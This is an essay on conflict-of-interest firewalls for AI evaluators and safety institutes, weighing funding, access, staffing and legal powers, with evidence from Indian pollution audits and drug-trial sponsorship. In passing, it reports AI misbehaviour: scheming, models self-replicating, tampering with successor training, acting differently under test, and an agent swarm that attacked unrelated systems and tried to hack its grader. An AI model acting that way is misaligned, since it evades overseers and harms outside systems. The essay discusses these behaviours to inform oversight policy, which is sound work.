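# Conflict-of-interest firewalls for AI safety institutes and evaluation bodies

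## How evaluators come to depend on the companies they assess

A conflict-of-interest firewall is a rule or structure that keeps a company's interests from influencing the people who assess it. Auditing, drug research and medical publishing all have such firewalls, some of them decades old. They are new in artificial intelligence because outside assessors are new. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Until about 2023, these companies did most of the testing of those models for danger themselves, even though they stood to gain from releasing them. Two kinds of outside body now do some of that testing, and both depend on the companies they test, above all for access to the models.

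### Institutes and third-party evaluators

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023 and has since renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers. The institute says its current priorities include testing how much a model can help someone carry out a chemical, biological or cyber attack, and whether it can complete long sequences of actions on its own.

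Taxpayers fund the British institute. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put its budget at £100 million, around ten times that of its American counterpart. But its founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator" and will not be responsible for decisions to release a model, and TIME found in January 2025 that it had no legal power to make a company do anything.

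The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce and originally called the US AI Safety Institute. It is also publicly funded and also started without compulsory powers. Its access to unreleased models depended on agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntarily in August 2024. Both bodies belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has also dropped "safety institutes" from its name and whose ten members include Kenya and the European Union. The network's *Best Practice* guide, which gives advice on automated testing, is meant for a different group, third-party evaluators.

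A third-party evaluator is an organisation that assesses an AI company's models or safety practices and is part of neither the company nor the government. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Donations pay for most of its work, and a contract with the European AI Office pays for a small part. METR has taken no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model time that they provide.

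Apollo Research made the opposite choice about payment. It started with philanthropic help (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*), but now generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It defends this policy as normal practice in established industries (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). Apollo is known for testing whether models scheme, meaning that they pursue their own goals while hiding that they do so, and says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and that a separate team would build safety products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, 2026).

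METR and Apollo have no legal power over AI companies, so they depend on the companies to give them access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the main reason a company would do so. Anthropic wants to account publicly for its safety decisions, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the evidence to outsiders, who publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team access close to that of its own employees, making them embedded evaluators (outside assessors who work within the company). Readers of the resulting report cannot check much of the evidence and have to rely on the judgment of whoever saw it.

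### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medical ethics and has three parts. The primary interest is the purpose a judgment ought to serve, which for an evaluator is an accurate account of what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. The secondary interest is something else the evaluator cares about, such as income, a career or a friendship, and is normally legitimate in itself. A conflict exists when the secondary interest risks unduly influencing the judgment. The Association for Information Systems similarly defines a conflict, in its guidance on research journals, as a source of influence that competes with the primary interest in objective reporting (AIS, 2026).

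The definition is based on risk, so saying that a tester has a conflict describes the tester's situation, not their behavior. A tester who owns shares in a company has a conflict even if their report on it is scrupulously accurate, and a careless tester with no ties to the company may write a bad report without having one. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* notes that a conflict, or the appearance of one, does not imply wrongdoing, and that a researcher with a financial interest may sometimes keep it and still do the research. UKRI, the British public research funder, agrees that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing, but tells its assessors that they must also be "seen to be impartial".

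Auditors describe what UKRI is asking with the terms independence in fact (being free of influence) and independence in appearance (being seen as free of influence by a reasonable outsider). METR applies a version of the outsider test to its own staff. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's policy, which has staff list every potential conflict in full and then ask whether a reasonable person with no link to METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading the list.

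Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who is sharply critical of today's AI evaluators, goes further and treats independence as ultimately a matter of what such an observer would perceive. This seems to give appearances too much weight, because an evaluator with a secret job offer looks independent until the offer comes out, and by then the report may already have suffered. But the emphasis on perception is understandable in this field. When outsiders can repeat a test, they can judge the result directly and worry less about who ran it. When the evidence is confidential, they mostly cannot do this, and the evaluator's visible ties become one of the few things they can use to judge the result.

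Conflicts of interest that persist can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision, through small steps that can each seem reasonable to the person taking them. An evaluator might soften one sentence to keep a meeting friendly, drop a line of inquiry that the company finds tiresome, and hire people who find the company's way of thinking natural.

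### Six channels of dependence

Payment is the most familiar source of dependence. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on what it finds, which removes the most direct form of the problem, but an evaluator can still depend on repeat business. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that relies on continuous demand from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments to stay on good terms with them. The terms of a single contract cannot remove this incentive, because it comes from the prospect of future contracts.

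Evaluators can also have financial ties to AI companies through their donors and investors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The gifts were unrestricted, Transluce owns no shares in AI developers, and neither company gave it anything directly. Still, 38% of its revenue came from people who worked at two companies it might assess, and if their wealth is largely in company shares, how much they can give in future will depend on the share price. An AI company's investment in an evaluator raises a related concern. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and that Goodfire became an embedded assessor at Anthropic's rival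 OpenAI in November 2026. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

Jobs create a conflict because evaluators and AI companies recruit the same people. METR's founder, who posts as elizabethbarnes, has written that METR competes directly with the companies for talent at a time of "skyrocketing" pay. Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators in METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment. People also move from companies to evaluators. The British institute hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A former employee may understand a company's systems better than anyone else on the team, but may also still have friends there or own shares in the company.

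Evaluators also depend on companies for access to their models, a subtler dependence that affects even government bodies that take no company money. In 2023 British officials asked the leading companies for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and such a company's most valuable asset. The companies refused. According to TIME, the officials dropped the request after concluding that they could run their tests through a chat interface. The magazine reported that they also came to think it more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to risk losing all access. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI safety institute, told TIME that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The refusal did not make any test result false, but it helped determine which tests the institute could run.

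A company may also control what evaluators publish after they have reached their conclusions. It may hold a redaction right, which is a contractual right to remove information from the report before it appears. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which may well be right. Readers received the conclusions and a description of what was missing. Companies don't always use this right. Anthropic had a veto over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) but made no redactions.

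Social ties are the hardest of the six to measure. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that METR might have to withdraw if held to the same standard. Shared convictions can create ties too. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and that has long treated advanced AI as a major danger. Bak-Coleman traces a loop in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities,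 those charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Such links show an opportunity for influence, but not that any particular finding changed. A shared fear of AI could as easily make an evaluator harsher as more lenient.

An evaluator can avoid one kind of dependence on companies and still have several others. METR refuses company money, yet it has depended on companies for model access, accepted redactions, and shared a building with some of their staff. Its founder wrote in the same online post that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

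### Five instruments and their targets

Other fields have built five main kinds of firewall, and each acts on a different part of this problem.

| Instrument | How it works | Channels it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Funding limits | A funding cap restricts the share of income from one company or industry; a pooled fund collects money from several companies and puts it under a body that none of them controls | Payment, and donors' holdings if the limit counts gifts from company staff |
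| Disclosure | The assessor publishes its ties so that readers can allow for them | All six, though it cuts none of them |
| Staff-movement rules | Cooling-off periods delay moves between assessor and company; limits on secondments restrict temporary postings; recusal takes a conflicted person off a case | Jobs, and staff members' own shareholdings |
| Exclusion of industry | The assessor keeps companies, and people who work for them, out of its funding and decisions | Payment, jobs, and social ties formed through work |
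| Legal powers | A law obliges companies to open their models and records, and can protect the assessor's right to publish | Access and publication |

The rules that AI evaluators and companies have written for themselves are strictest about money and ownership. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluators with more than a hundred signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that AI companies not own or govern these evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. It also asks for full editorial control. It sets no specific minimum for job offers and friendships, which fall under a general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts. Anthropic's own test is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should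 not depend on it financially or operationally. Read literally, the operational condition is difficult to satisfy for people who work inside the company's systems at its invitation.

Legal powers to demand access are rarer. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a right of access to general-purpose models, and draft detailed rules would extend it to model weights and to every level of access that a developer's own employees have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. An assessor with that right has less need to stay on good terms with a company, although a government may have its own reasons to favour the industry.

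A rule that limits one kind of dependence on AI companies can make another harder to avoid. METR's founder wrote in the post that METR was open to donations from AI company employees other than senior decision-makers, provided the total stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses all such donations. This makes its income more independent of the companies, but it also rules out wealthy donors who are interested in the subject, while METR still has to raise enough to hire researchers whom the companies would pay more.

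## Four views on how far evaluators should stand from AI companies

METR gave up donations from AI company employees to gain more distance from the companies, which left it with a smaller pool of donors. People who write about AI evaluation disagree about how much evaluators should give up for such distance, though hardly any deny that evaluators have ties to the companies. Some would keep the industry's money and staff out of evaluation. Others would ban the worst ties and disclose the rest. Several evaluators, and the head of Anthropic, care most about getting assessors inside the companies, where they can see how staff train and use the models. Their critics answer that a company can end any arrangement it entered voluntarily, so only a government can provide a real check. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and some combine parts of two.

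### Separation: keep the industry's money and people out

Bak-Coleman uses an analogy with the oil industry to argue that evaluators should keep their distance from AI companies. He imagines that the companies are BP and Shell, the charities have a name like "Carboniferous Giving", and the organisations checking on the companies call themselves "Cleaner Futures". He expects readers to distrust those organisations, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He poses the same hypothetical for tobacco, pharmaceuticals and nuclear technology.

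Bak-Coleman bases the comparison on a map he drew of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations and their links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism. Some people have worked in all three kinds of organisation. The chief executive of Guidelight, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, directed the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded a forecasting institute that effective altruist donors fund. Bak-Coleman says the map is incomplete and that he relied heavily on AI to build it, so individual links may need checking. The general pattern is harder to dispute, because METR and Transluce publish similar facts about themselves.

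He also expects the defence that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual conduct is irrelevant. He doubts that a nonprofit between the investors and the evaluators cuts off the investors' influence.

Gyges traces one such route in detail. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and that programme gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that the donors always expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. If METR's budget depends partly on people whose wealth rises with Anthropic's value, a strict separationist will object even if nobody planned the route.

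The tobacco comparison predates the current dispute. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared large technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of science. It argued that both industries used funding to look socially responsible, influence what universities did, affect which questions scientists studied, and find sympathetic academics they could use. Influence over questions is the most relevant to evaluators because it leaves no false result to find. A company-funded evaluator may run only sound tests but never design the one that would have embarrassed the company.

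Bak-Coleman does not propose a rule, but the one that follows most naturally from the tobacco comparison would bar assessors from taking money from AI companies or from people with large holdings in them. It would also bar recent or prospective company employees from assessment work.

Opponents of such a rule doubt that enough qualified evaluators would be left. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, argued in a 2025 report on third-party assessments that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It also said that few people combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field such as biosecurity. AI companies have an interest in saying so, but METR's difficulty in competing with them for staff also suggests a shortage. The tobacco comparison is also weaker because a laboratory can buy cigarettes and test them without the manufacturer's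 help, whereas an unreleased AI model exists only on computers that its developer controls. An evaluator who breaks off relations with the developer may lose access to the model.

Separationists can reply that experts are scarce partly because the industry and its investors have paid for so much of the field, and that public money could train others. That would take years, and whether the delay is acceptable depends on how dangerous one thinks the next models will be. Bak-Coleman dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as "crank", so in his view waiting carries little risk, but many of the people he criticises believe there is very little time.

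### Managed conflict: ban the worst ties and declare the rest

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter is the most developed statement of the view that evaluators can accept some ties to AI companies. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of catastrophe from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is much more doubtful about such predictions. Several heads of evaluation organisations also signed.

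Besides the limits on ownership and payment, the signatories want protection from retaliation. A company should not be able to sue an evaluator or cut off its funding for reaching an unflattering conclusion, and the evaluator should have a reliable source of funds if it does reach one. They want each company to admit several evaluation organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's own staff. Evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without management filtering what they say. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only listed interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety.

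These conditions assume that a tie does the most harm when someone can use it as leverage. A friendship with a company engineer may slightly bias an evaluator's judgment, but a contract that the company can cancel after a bad report lets it punish the evaluator directly. Having several evaluators also helps, because an unusually lenient report will stand out.

The Frontier Model Forum's reason for accepting ties is more practical. Companies use outside assessors for different jobs, and the Forum lists three. In confirmation, assessors check the company's work, for instance by re-running a test that put a model just below a danger threshold. In robustness assessment, they choose their own methods, which may include trying to break the model's safeguards. In supplementation, they provide expertise the company lacks, as when biologists help it design a test for internal use.

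How much independence an assessor needs depends on the job. A biologist who helps to design a company's internal test is in effect a consultant, and readers have little reason to want that biologist to be independent of the company. A problem arises if the biologist's employer is later asked to confirm the results, because it would be checking its own work. The Frontier Model Forum allows companies to combine the three functions, so a rule on conflicts would have to cover the combination as well as each function.

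Apollo Research argues for working closely with many companies at once. Detecting scheming takes skills that developers have little commercial reason to build. An outside group can concentrate those skills and apply them at several companies, though each developer will always know its own training runs better. An evaluator with several clients also depends less on each of them. Apollo notes that this only works if outside review of training becomes normal across the industry, and a company can still decline it.

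An important difference between the evaluators' and the companies' versions of managed conflict is how much access evaluators should get. The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". It also accepts open-ended assessments by a company's own staff if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original testing. Many critics of the industry would not call that outside evaluation.

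Separationists object most strongly to letting evaluators judge whether their own conflicts are under control. Bak-Coleman insists that an organisation cannot declare itself independent, yet evaluators helped to write and sign the letter that defines independence for them. The letter requires evaluators to be "meaningfully" independent and to have no other "significant" business with the company. Both words can be read generously, and an evaluator and a rival could honestly disagree about them. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which would take the decision away from the conflicted party but leave the ties themselves in place. The letter's signatories accept that their conditions are a beginning and want such rules to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", but they do not say who should enforce them.

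### Access first: an evaluator at a distance cannot see the risk

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, the nearly finished version available shortly before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is no longer enough. First, some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. For example, a misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, including whether its monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to alarms. Third, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

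Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Even an evaluator with no financial or social ties to OpenAI would have missed it.

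When Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, they had only the internal version to go on, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Outside reviewers in that position can find weak reasoning, but they have no good way of finding evidence that the company left out. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes the point. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his remark that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from Anthropic's long safety reports.

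Some researchers consider access essential to auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification that draws on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which excludes evaluations based only on public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that would hold up even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor.

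*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that having evaluators work inside the company also allows stronger security, a common concern when outsiders handle secrets. It proposes starting with how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. It recommends that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear route for raising urgent problems.

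Amodei makes embedded evaluators the first step in a plan to slow the development of AI. They would check that a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He argues that competitors and the public have little reason to trust a company's promise to slow down if nobody outside can verify that the company is keeping it. He also thinks time is short, and in September 2026 he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

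He cites the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison answers one objection well, because it shows that outsiders can work within a company for long periods and see confidential information without making the business impossible to run.

Critics say the comparison with bank supervision leaves out the supervisors' power. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), carried a CNBC report in which Julie Andersen Hill, a banking regulation specialist and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, explained the difference. American bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators Amodei proposed could only investigate and report. Hill said that if the company picks the evaluators, controls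 what they see and can ignore their conclusions, they look much like an internal compliance department, which Anthropic could set up today on its own.

I would not go as far as Hill does.

Evaluators who can report risks but not veto a release can still change a company's decision. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, said in the same report that evaluators can document a risk the developer missed, forcing the developer to make its decision with that risk in mind. But the company still decides, and it may also control what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's October 2026 assessment.

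Apollo Research has a stake in this argument. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months working within OpenAI. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) still warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Public authority: a check that the company cannot end

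Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they become a nuisance, whereas nobody can opt out of oversight that the law requires. Gyges adds that even a perfectly independent METR could not keep track of everything that happens at Anthropic, because METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

Gyges also argues that societies rarely let an industry regulate itself, and that the best-known exceptions are age ratings for films, music and video games, where government control would threaten free speech. Unlike the AI industry, those industries don't regularly warn that their products could endanger human survival. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also asks whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was leading the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief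 executive proposed the rules.

OpenAI has since shown how a voluntary promise can weaken. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. In November the company signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of the pledge. He also noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to act, which is to its credit but also means that nobody could hold it to the original pledge.

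Other critics doubt that access alone achieves much. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the related problem of ensuring that outsiders' access produces useful results.

The essay *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and treats voluntary evaluation as harmful. It argues that evaluations only make sense alongside laws that require outside audits and action when the results are worrying. It says that those laws do not exist and that evaluation work draws effort away from passing them. The claim about missing laws is now too sweeping, since the European Commission has a legal right of access to general-purpose models. Evaluators can also do both testing and political work. For example, Apollo Research's chief executive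 has testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate. Voluntary testing may still reassure legislators who would otherwise have acted, but this is hard to prove or disprove.

Amodei is closer to this camp than some of his critics acknowledge. His September essay called on governments to require other leading companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements of proposed legislation. Anthropic's own arrangement remains voluntary until such a law passes.

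The strongest evidence against relying on public authority comes from banking too. Hill acknowledged that supervisors with all those powers failed to prevent major bank collapses, and that critics often accused them afterwards of growing too close to the banks. Constant supervision is also expensive, and large firms can absorb the cost more easily than small ones, so it may protect the companies it is meant to restrain. Some critics already suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety fears to obtain rules that would shield them from competition and liability. A government inspectorate would also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as everyone else, and a legal power to enter a company would not by itself remove the conflict of interest of an inspector who hopes to work there.

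### What the disagreement turns on

This dispute is partly about values, such as how much public trust should count when there is no sign of actual bias, but much of it depends on facts that other fields have had decades to gather.

Three of the factual questions concern money. The most basic is whether payment by an assessed company changes what assessors find. If it does so even when the assessors are honest and the contract is careful, managed conflict looks much less attractive. A small effect would make separation an expensive precaution. The second question is which funding rules help, and in particular whether passing money through a foundation or a pooled fund removes the donor's influence or only makes it harder to see. The third is whether disclosure protects readers. Managed conflict relies heavily on it, but publishing a tie helps readers only if they know how to allow for it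 and do so.

The questions about staffing are harder to separate. Former company employees may bring knowledge that evaluators cannot get elsewhere, but they may also go easy on old colleagues or future employers. Evidence on how staff movement affects judgment would help show whether a cooling-off period is enough. The case for excluding industry altogether depends on whether exclusion has worked where governments have tried it, most notably under the international tobacco treaty, and on whether it could work when the industry holds most of the expertise.

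Supporters of putting access first need to know whether contracts and professional norms can limit an evaluator's dependence on the company that gives it access. The obvious comparison is with inspectors who work inside banks and nuclear plants, although they have legal powers that AI evaluators lack. The remaining questions about the law are which kinds of access and publication it can compel, and whether a government that wants its AI industry to succeed has fewer conflicts of interest than the evaluators it would replace.

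## Does payment by the assessed company change the findings?

An assessor who hopes for repeat business runs a risk whatever they write. A candid report may lose them the client, and a softened one may bring a penalty if someone finds out. In purely financial terms, softening pays when

*p* × *L* > *q* × *F*

*L* is the future income the assessor could lose by being candid, and *p* is the probability of losing it. *F* is the penalty for a false report, and *q* is the probability that someone detects the falsehood and imposes the penalty.

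Few assessors would make this calculation deliberately, but it can still shape a market. If clients choose their own assessors, lenient firms will win work from strict ones, even when everyone at both is sincere.

### A worked example

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $500) for a yearly pollution audit. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row.

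Suppose an auditor finds in the first year that a plant is breaking a pollution limit. Reporting this puts two more years of fees, worth 48,000 rupees, at risk. If there is an even chance that the plant will hire someone else in response, the auditor's expected loss from reporting is 24,000 rupees.

The regulator could, however, strike off an auditor who filed false reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, so a one-year ban would cost a fully booked team 360,000 rupees. If the chance of such a ban is 2%, a false report has an expected cost of 7,200 rupees, and the auditor still makes a net gain of 16,800 rupees by softening the report. The fee, the three-year rule and the 15-plant limit are real, but the probabilities and the length of the ban are assumptions.

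| Arrangement | Expected cost of candour (rupees) | Expected cost of a false report (rupees) | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant appoints and pays; 2% chance of a ban | 24,000 | 7,200 | Softening, by 16,800 |
| Central fund pays, but plant still appoints | 24,000 | 7,200 | Softening, by 16,800 |
| Regulator appoints at random | 0 | 7,200 | Candour, by 7,200 |
| Plant appoints and pays; regulator rechecks 20% of reports | 24,000 | 72,000 | Candour, by 48,000 |
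| Regulator appoints at random and rechecks 20% | 0 | 72,000 | Candour, by 72,000 |

In this example, sending the fee through a central fund achieves nothing on its own, because the plant still chooses the auditor. Random appointment works because the auditor has nothing to lose by being candid. Rechecks also work if they expose the false report and the regulator actually imposes the ban. If the penalty were instead a fine of 60,000 rupees, a 20% chance of paying it would cost the auditor only 12,000 rupees on average, and an auditor whom the plant could drop would still do better by softening the report.

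The inequality leaves out the cost of doing the work. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor spent about 26,000 rupees to travel to a plant, take samples and analyse them properly. An auditor whom the regulator appoints at random but almost never checks could save that money by inventing the readings, at an expected cost of 7,200 rupees. Random appointment removes the reason to please the plant, but the regulator also has to recheck readings to remove the temptation to skip the work.

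Some psychologists doubt that incentives are the main problem. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that were the whole explanation, changing the terms of the auditors' job would do little. The experiment in Gujarat partly tested this.

### Changing who appoints, pays and rechecks

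Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because inspections had failed to control pollution. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and almost nobody checked the reports. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, far less than it cost to take the measurements.

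Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system and left the rest under the old one. They assigned each of the 233 plants an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work with a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

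The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93% of plants under the old system met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant. When the engineers took their own readings at a sample of these plants, 59% were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

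The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported fewer compliant readings at the plants with the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the researchers had recruited more honest auditors, and suggests that auditors can change. Some false reporting remained under the new system, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

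About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group made the estimated drop larger. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

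This is the best available evidence that an assessor's terms of work affect what the assessor reports, because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random. It does not show how much of the problem came from payment by the plant, because the four changes were introduced together and the sample was too small to test each one separately. No group of plants kept choosing their own auditors while a central pool paid the fee, so the arrangement in the second row of the table above remains untested.

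The researchers did find hints about what each part did. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a surprise recheck, presumably because they realised it could happen again. Both observations suggest that checking matters a great deal, but neither comes from random assignment.

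The regulator acted on the results. According to 3ie, an organisation that supported the study, the regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 provided for random allocation, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. The trial lasted only two years, however, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Influence that quality checks miss

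An auditor in Gujarat could favor a plant by writing down a false number. Someone testing a drug for its manufacturer can also favor the drug in subtler ways, and evidence from medicine suggests that these matter more than fraud.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion,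 although the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low-quality. Only four papers addressed harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference there.

The reviewers then looked for flaws that might explain the gap. Using the standard checks for bias in medical trials, they asked whether the investigators had assigned patients to treatments at random, hidden the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, kept track of everyone, and reported all the outcomes they had planned to measure. Sponsored studies did no worse than others on any of these, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment.

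The standard checks miss the difference because they mostly cover how soundly a trial answered its question, not the choice of question. For example, a company could flawlessly run a trial that tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can affect a result, from framing the question and designing the study to analysing the data and putting "spin" on the conclusions. Lundh and colleagues found a sign of spin in sponsored studies, whose conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies did.

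*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a review of reviews on how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight, found much the same in nutrition. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 with no industry sponsor. The two groups had similar risk-of-bias scores, so here too a reader could not have spotted the difference from the usual quality checks. Four sponsored reviews are far too few to estimate the size of the effect.

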